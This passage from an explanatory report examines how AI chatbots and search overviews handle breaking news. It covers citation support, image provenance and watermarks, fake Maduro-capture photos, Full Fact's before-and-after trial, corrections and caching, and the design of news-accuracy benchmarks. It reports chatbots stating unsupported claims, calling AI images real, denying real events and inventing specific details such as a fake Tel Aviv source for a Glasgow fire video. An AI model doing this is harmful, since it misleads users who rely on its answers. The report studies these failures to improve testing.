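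An overview contains about 13 claims on average, and only 42% of overviews had support for every claim. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of overviews (0.89^13) would have been fully supported, so the unsupported claims are concentrated in some of the overviews.

The AI company Oumi found a similar share with 1,609 factual questions. About 91% of the overviews contained the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported. According to The Decoder, accuracy improved between Google's Gemini 2 and Gemini 3, but the share of right answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%, so users were less able to confirm a right answer from the links.

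Several features of the Washington University study affect how to read the 11%:

- The software did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.
- Some pages had changed before the software read them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because weather pages had updated their forecasts. Saving the passage when the overview appeared would have avoided this.
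- A model, Grok 4.1 Fast, did the checking. Two people reviewed 100 of its verdicts and upheld 98, including all 60 in the three unsupported categories. But one of the 20 "clear" verdicts was too generous, and 5% of all the "clear" claims would be about 4,100 claims.
- The rules for splitting up the overviews allowed only claims about the world, not about sources. The study therefore cannot show how often an overview turned "officials said" into a fact.

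Google replied to NPR that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and run related searches in the background. Drawing on several pages does not explain the result, because the researchers compared each claim with all the cited pages. The background searches may explain how a correct claim got into an overview, but a user who opens the cited pages still won't find it.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical overviews, handled missing pages better. It labelled a claim unsupported only if the software could read all the pages cited for it, and used a separate label when a page was unavailable. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. The study could score only about half of the 24,060 statements.

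### Signed credentials and watermarks

Reports of events often come with photographs, which need records of their own. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, maintains a standard called Content Credentials. A camera or editing program that follows it writes a history of the file, which may include when and where it was created, later edits, and any use of AI. The camera or program then calculates a hash, a string of characters that changes if any part of the file does, and signs the history with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the history and whether the file has changed since.

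A valid credential is good evidence of a file's origin and edits, but C2PA warns that provenance alone cannot show whether content "is true, accurate or factual". Suppose a video is captioned as showing Varga leaving the ministry for the last time. The camera's credential could show that the footage was recorded last year and the caption is wrong, but the credential would be just as valid if someone had staged the scene this morning with an actor. A signature from an unknown person also gives a model little basis for deciding whether to trust the file.

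The history may be incomplete or missing too. If someone crops a picture in a program that does not support the standard, the credential may not record the crop. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploads, resizing and screenshots can remove or break the signed data, so the company now also watermarks its images.

The watermark, Google's SynthID, is a pattern in the pixels that people cannot see but software can detect. It contains much less information than a credential but often survives a screenshot. In October 2026 Google opened its detector to the public. The detector covers files made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and will soon cover Apple's, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

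Detecting the watermark is strong evidence that someone used one of these tools. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports Google's own tests of a related version, which detected 99.72% of watermarks with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A detection was therefore nearly 1,000 times as likely when the watermark was present as when it was absent. But the watermark also appears when someone edits a real photograph with AI, so it does not show that the scene is invented.

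Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence, just as a model's failure to mention an event is weak evidence when its coverage is poor. Suppose 60% of fake news photographs come from tools the detector covers, and the watermark survives in 80% of those. The detector would then catch 48% of fakes. Finding no watermark would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.52, which would lower the probability that a photograph is fake from 50% to only 34%. OpenAI tells developers not to treat "not detected" as proof that a person made the file.

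Simple changes can also make a detector miss an AI image. The EBU saw SynthID miss a Google AI image that had been photographed on a screen, and Reuters found in a July test that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

### Fake photographs of a real arrest

When US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, fake pictures spread before any official photograph was available. The most widely shared early image showed him between two US Drug Enforcement Administration agents. It looked like a photograph of a television screen, which made it harder to check. Fact-checkers still found the SynthID watermark in small areas of a clearer copy, according to EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. Every picture in an Instagram series of Maduro at an airfield also contained the watermark. President Trump later posted a photograph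 of Maduro aboard a US warship in a grey tracksuit, and the fakes had shown him in different clothes.

A watermark detector alone would not have exposed every fake. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, describes a 2022 photograph of a handcuffed Viktor Medvedchuk, a pro-Russian Ukrainian politician, that someone had altered by adding Maduro's head. The head was noticeably too large for the body, and finding the original photograph confirmed that the picture was fake.

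A model that discovered these fakes could easily conclude, wrongly, that the capture hadn't happened, especially on a morning when two AI systems were already denying it. People make fake pictures of real events as well as invented ones, so a fake is weak evidence about whether the event happened. The model should stop counting the picture as evidence, but the other evidence is as strong as before. It should therefore keep separate records for the claim that US forces captured Maduro, which was true, and the claim that a certain picture shows the capture, which was false.

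### Full Fact's before-and-after test

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, made the same distinction in a trial that began in February 2026. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check of it, and asked again afterwards to see whether the answers had improved.

Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and one entry may cover several models. Full Fact does not give the number of questions it asked, so the total cannot be read as an error rate.

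One claim concerned a Ryanair flight on which a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window. The incident was real, but a picture of the cabin window was AI-generated, and three of the five models called the picture genuine. The table shows what happened to this error and some others.

| Subject | Before the fact check | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ryanair window image | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro called it real | All three corrected |
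| Green Party campaign video in Bengali | Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash took it for an election victory | Both corrected |
| AI image of Earth, supposedly from Artemis II | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro called it real | Grok corrected; both Gemini models still wrong |
| Real 2020 video of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates | Gemini 3.1 Pro called it AI-generated | Still wrong |
| Fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it real | Grok still wrong |
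| Zohran Mamdani, mayor of New York | Grok attributed an invented remark to him | Remark corrected, but Grok denied that he was mayor |

The video from the Emirates shows that treating more images as fake would not solve the problem. Precise details can also be wrong. When ChatGPT was shown a video of a fire in Glasgow, it wrote that the video matched footage from a named street in Tel Aviv and gave the date on which an Israeli outlet had supposedly first posted it.

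Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, so publication probably caused at least part of the improvement. Other answers may have improved by chance or because other outlets had covered the claim by then. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually respond better when asked to look at the evidence again. Asking each question twice before publication would have shown how much of the improvement came from repetition.

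Google objected that Full Fact used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims in a retest. The objection is fair for the two Gemini 2.5 models. The retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact had contacted Google, when the published fact checks were already online for Gemini to find. OpenAI also objected to the developer channel, and pointed out that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. But a model that could not open an image should have withheld judgement on it.

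### What a service owes users after a wrong answer

The reporters in Full Fact's trial asked again, but an ordinary user who was told that the Ryanair picture was real may never do so. A better answer for the next person does not help that user. Companies often correct errors without reaching the people who have already read them. After NPR told Microsoft about failed answers, the same searches stopped producing AI summaries, and Google updated some of its own.

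Newsroom rules call for correcting an error where people saw or heard it, such as on the same broadcast. A chatbot company could do better, because it often stores conversations and can identify who received an answer. If each answer included claim records, software could, within minutes of a retraction, find every answer that relied on the *Courier*.

The right message depends on what the model wrote:

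- **It asserted that Varga had resigned, and she had not.** The service owes the user a correction.
- **It accurately relayed the *Courier*'s report.** The user should still learn that the paper has withdrawn it.
- **Its answer was true at the time, and Varga has since returned to office.** The user needs an update, not an apology.

A reasonable rule is to notify users of an error when they could still act on it or when it harms someone else. That includes a wrong medicine dose or evacuation route and a false accusation of theft against Pavel Orin, the shop assistant, but not a wrong football score. If the company notified everyone about every error, people would soon ignore the messages. It would also have to keep a searchable record of who asked about what, which would reduce users' privacy.

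When the user is still in the conversation, none of these costs applies, and the model should correct itself as soon as it finds the error:

> Correction: at 11:20 I told you that Ana Varga had resigned. That was wrong. The *Courier* has withdrawn its report, and the ministry says she is still in office.

This follows the AP's rule against calling a correction a clarification. It repeats the false claim once so the user knows which part of the earlier answer to discard.

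A model should also check a correction before accepting it, because a user who writes "that's wrong" has made another report, which may be mistaken too. A model may introduce a new error while fixing the old one, as Grok's answer about Mamdani shows. Changing only the claim in question and checking the new sentence against its source would reduce that risk.

### Cached answers and saved memories

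To save time and computing power, a service can store the answer to a common question and reuse it. Suppose 200 people an hour ask about Varga and the service reuses one answer for 24 hours. If the *Courier* retracts its story after the first hour, another 4,600 people will receive the withdrawn report. A one-hour limit would reduce that to 200 at most.

A short time limit on stored answers wastes computing power when the facts rarely change, so the limit should depend on the claim. A service with claim records can also delete a stored answer as soon as its source changes. The service should show the user the date of the search, since a later date would make an old answer look current.

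Saved memories can preserve an error for much longer. Some chatbots keep notes from earlier conversations, such as "the user is worried about rail plans since Varga resigned". If the note gives no date or source for the resignation, the model may assume months later that the user reported it, and so mistake its own error for confirmation from another person. The software should either save the claim's record with the note, or save only that the user is interested in rail plans and let the model look up the minister again.

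Errors learned in training are the hardest to remove. A developer can delete a stored answer or a note in seconds, but a false report in the model's weights may remain until the company trains a new model. Morgan Wack and other researchers have found that fact checks in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers about false claims, according to NPR. Until a correction is in the training data, the model depends on a search to find it.

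## Testing how a model handles recent claims

Developers need tests to find out whether a model follows their rules for searching, attribution and corrections. Three audits of AI news answers, published between October 2025 and the summer of 2026, had headline failure rates of 45%, nearly 36% and about 25%, in order of date. The decline does not show that chatbots improved, because the three teams asked different questions, tested different chatbots and counted different things as failures.

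### The BBC and EBU audit

The 45% comes from BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the audit behind the toolkit of 38 failure types. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and were not chosen to provoke mistakes. 271 journalists rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one. Some of those answers were to local questions, and the headline figures cover only the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

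The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of these answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). An accuracy issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15–24% for the other assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34% and the sourcing rate about 18%.

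The wording of the prompts may have made sourcing look worse. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to see how the assistants handled their work. Few users write this, and it may have led the assistants to choose some odd sources. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on one of the broadcaster's satirical segments. But broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted those blocks during the test, which made their articles easier to find than usual.

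Results also varied greatly by question. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organisers had to finalise the questions well in advance, so the audit probably included few developing stories. It may therefore overstate how well models handle breaking news.

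The BBC had run a similar study on its own about six months earlier. Among the BBC's answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller fall in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. The comparison is also rough because the first study used paid versions of three assistants, which should have improved its results, and could include newer stories, which should have worsened them.

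Refusals fell from 3% in the first study to 0.5% in the second, but models still wrongly denied real events. For example, two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied in Finnish that they had not been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

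### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NPR and NewsGuard ran a narrower test of whether chatbots repeat foreign propaganda. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, all with web access.

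NPR judged each answer by asking:

1. Did it open with a correct yes or no, or by challenging the false premise of a leading question?
2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer counted as a debunk if it got three yeses, a complete failure if it got three noes, and "muddled" otherwise. On average the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories, and the remaining quarter includes both muddled answers and complete failures.

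The chatbots also had a lower rate of complete failure than traditional search engines, which NPR had to judge by a different rule. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one fact check at the bottom was enough to pass, although many users would never reach it. This rule is generous to search engines, so the chatbots' advantage may be larger than the results suggest. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than either the chatbots or the search results. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story most of the time, although they appeared for fewer than half of the questions.

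Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first objection is right if the aim is to measure how often ordinary users receive false answers, but it matters less if the aim is to find out whether propaganda can get into an answer. The second is partly right, because the rules make no allowance for withholding. Answering a neutral question with "I can't confirm this" could not count as a debunk, because a debunk had to open with a correct yes or no. That requirement is reasonable when a good fact check is available, but an hour after a rumour appears, withholding may be the best response.

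The sample is also smaller than the total of 180 answers suggests, because the six chatbots each answered 30 questions about only 15 stories, all tested in English. A single story that misled every chatbot on both questions about it would lower the overall debunking rate by almost 7 percentage points.

### Forum AI's study of election answers

Forum AI, which builds automated judges from experts' opinions, used far more questions. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, it gave 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. Former officials, economists, journalists and others helped define a good answer, and Forum AI adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time.

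Nearly 36% of chatbot answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Across all subjects, the rate was about 30%, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. Some errors were small, such as a share price a few dollars off. Others were more serious, such as Gemini's statement that certain health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65–67%, when the average approved increase was about 22%.

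The judges disagreed with the experts 14% of the time, which leaves some doubt about these rates. But the judges cannot have wrongly flagged 14% of ChatGPT's accurate answers, because they found errors in only 9% of all its answers.

Forum AI found that 90% of election answers were flawed, but this figure covers political bias and poor sources as well as factual errors, so it is not an error rate. Across all subjects, about 30% of answers had an error, almost a quarter failed on neutrality and about 15% cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer had more than one of these faults, they would account for only about 70% of answers. So the election answers must have done much worse on bias or sources, or the 90% includes other sourcing faults.

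### Why the results do not show a trend

| | BBC and EBU | Forum AI | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers collected | May–June 2025 | Months before May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Questions | 30 common news questions | 3,136 prompts on politics, the economy and other subjects | 30 questions about 15 false stories |
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI |
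| Graders | 271 journalists | AI judges | NPR, using NewsGuard's fact checks |
| Headline failure | 45% had a significant issue | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error | About 25% did not debunk the story |

Suppose Ana Varga has resigned, and a chatbot correctly says so but links to an irrelevant page. The BBC and EBU journalists could count this as a significant sourcing issue. Forum AI would find no factual error. NPR would not have asked the question, because the story is true.

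A test's format can change the results as much as switching models would. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the two-week Stanford test in which Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of same-day, multiple-choice news questions correctly. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, average accuracy across six chatbots fell from 87% to about 71%.

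Old results also continue to be cited. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) put the 45% alongside new survey figures on chatbot use, although the 45% came from answers that were more than a year old. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat one method with comparable questions. EBU (2025) reported that its members were looking for ways to do this on a rolling basis.

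### Tests that contain only false stories

Like NewsGuard's own audits of 2024 and 2025, the NPR test contains only false stories, so it rewards a model that denies everything.

Suppose a better test has 50 false stories and 50 true but surprising ones, and a model accepts every story it does not deny. Model A denies 90% of both kinds, so it gets 45 false stories and 5 true ones right, or 50 out of 100. Model B denies 75% of the false stories and 10% of the true ones, so on average it gets 37.5 false stories and 45 true ones right, or 82.5 out of 100.

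| | False stories denied | True stories denied | Score on false stories only | Score on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Model B | 75% | 10% | 75% | 82.5% |

A test with only false stories would rank Model A first, even though Model A is equally likely to deny true and false stories. Its denials therefore give no information about whether a story is true (a likelihood ratio of 1). Model B is 7.5 times as likely to deny a false story as a true one (75% versus 10%).

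The combined score depends on the mix of true and false stories. If 90 out of 100 were true, Model A would score 18% and Model B 88.5%. Researchers should publish the two denial rates separately so readers can calculate the score for any mix.

Models sometimes reject true news, as ChatGPT and Perplexity did after the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models 1,800 genuine articles and asked whether each was real or fake. GPT-5.2 called 12.1% of the hard news and 20.9% of the entertainment news fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made very few such errors. The models could not search or answer "I don't know", so these rates may not apply to a chatbot in normal use.

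Lai also found that telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected about half of its false alarms. The share of fake articles it caught barely changed, from 51% to 54%, so a test with only fake articles would have shown almost none of this improvement.

### Designing a better test

A better test would use true and false claims that seem equally surprising. Otherwise, a model could do well by judging claims only by how surprising they seem. Researchers could ask people who have not seen the news how likely each event is, then pair true and false claims with similar estimates. For example, the true report of Maduro's capture might be paired with a false report that foreign troops had seized another president.

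The test should include events from before and after the model's training cutoff. The stated cutoff is not enough to sort them, because a model may have more or less information than its developer says. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a useful check, in which researchers asked GPT-4o mini about each event and excluded 12 that it already had information about. They then asked it to judge false claims about the remaining eight and give the basis for each verdict. The model often had general knowledge that counted against a claim, even when it had no information about the event. For example, it could reject a story about the World Economic Forum implanting microchips without any information about that year's meeting. The final set had 240 false claims and only 40 true ones, so a model that denied everything would have scored 86% on simple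 accuracy.

Testers should then present each claim under four conditions: without search, with live search, with supplied pages that all copy one report, and with supplied pages that report the event independently. Comparing the first two shows how much search helps. In the Stanford test, turning search off lowered accuracy on American and Canadian news by 31 to 46 percentage points. Comparing the last two shows whether the model's confidence depends on the number of independent sources or only on the number of pages. It should rise with independent reports but hardly at all with copies.

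A test should also ask about each claim with both a neutral question and a leading one. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real events, such as the organisation behind a statistic. Accuracy fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Noticing the false detail and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed 78% of the false details but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 noticed 59% and answered 70% correctly. A test should score both, because a warning about the question helps the user even when the answer is wrong. Each model received only 100 of these questions, all in English.

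Researchers should repeat the questions over several days, from the first report until well after a confirmation or correction. Full Fact did this on a small scale when it asked again after publishing. Repeating them within a day is also useful, because answers can vary between runs. When Lai reran 249 articles that DeepSeek had wrongly called fake, using the same prompt and settings, 94 of the verdicts changed. Lai reran only errors, so the model's other verdicts were probably more stable.

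### Scoring the four responses

The score for each answer should depend on the evidence available at the time. On 30 June 2026, while NPR's mistaken report of Justice Alito's retirement was online, relaying it with attribution was a good answer. A test that scored answers only on whether the report turned out to be true would have given full marks to a model that denied it without evidence.

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this kind of scoring. It tested 18 models on claims about 737 news events from November 2025, with evidence that stopped three days before the event, on the day, or three days after it. In one version of the test, the right answer was "ambiguous" whenever the evidence so far could not settle the claim. That was the right answer for 3,698 of the 4,392 claims at the earliest cutoff and for 1,489 at the latest.

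This creates the opposite problem from a test with only false stories. At the earliest date, a model that always answered "ambiguous" would be right 84% of the time, while the best of the 18 models reached 83%. *LiveFact* therefore also reports macro F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. By that measure, always answering "ambiguous" scores about 0.30, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.64.

Weighing errors by their harm can still favour a model that withholds everything. Suppose asserting a falsehood or denying a truth counts as 9 units of harm and withholding a truth counts as 1, as with Varga's resignation. On the 100 stories above, Model A would average 4.5 units per story and Model B about 1.6. A model that withheld every time would average only 0.5, but it would be useless. Testers should therefore include many claims that good evidence has already settled, and report how often the model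 correctly asserts or denies them.

A full set of results would show how often the model asserted, relayed, withheld or denied claims, with true and false claims counted separately. It would also include a Brier score for the model's stated confidence and show whether each relayed claim named the right source.

The test needs a fairly large number of claims. If a model denied 5 out of 50 true stories, its real rate of wrong denials could plausibly be from 4% to 21%. If it denied 20 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 7% to 15%, provided the stories are unrelated. A round with 200 true and 200 false claims, each tested in two wordings under four conditions, would take 3,200 answers per model, about as many as Forum AI collected from each chatbot. AI judges could do most of the grading if people checked a sample.

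### What existing benchmarks cover

Several benchmarks already contain parts of this design. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) built the questions in *LiveNewsBench* from news after the models' cutoffs to separate what a model finds by searching from what it remembers. They plan to replace the questions every quarter. But they exclude any question whose answer might change, which removes the hardest part of breaking news. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) introduced RealTimeNews-25, which contains 3,487 articles about recent events with little supporting evidence.

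| Test | Parts of the design it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Same-day news; search on and off; true and false premises | Mostly multiple choice; does not follow a story over time |
| *LiveFact* | Real, fake and ambiguous claims; evidence from three dates; credit for withholding | Supplies the evidence, so does not test search |
| Zhang and colleagues | Events after the cutoff; multi-step searches; regular updates | Only settled facts; no false claims |
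| NPR and NewsGuard | Real propaganda; neutral and leading questions; live search | No true stories; no credit for withholding |
| BBC/EBU | Real audience questions; many languages; detailed checks of sources | Few developing stories; no search-off comparison |
| Lai | False alarms on genuine news | Old articles; no search; no option to withhold |

None of these tests compares copied reports with independent ones. Schuster and colleagues' experiment with repeated tables did, and Learn2Discern varied the reliability of the source, but neither used breaking news. A new test could apply their methods to real events by editing the set of pages a model receives.

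Such tests also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra's training cutoff is 30 April 2026, so its training text may include coverage of every event in the Stanford test and in the 2025 editions of *LiveFact* and *LiveNewsBench*. For that model, those questions partly test memory, and researchers would need events from May 2026 or later to test how it handles news it has not seen.
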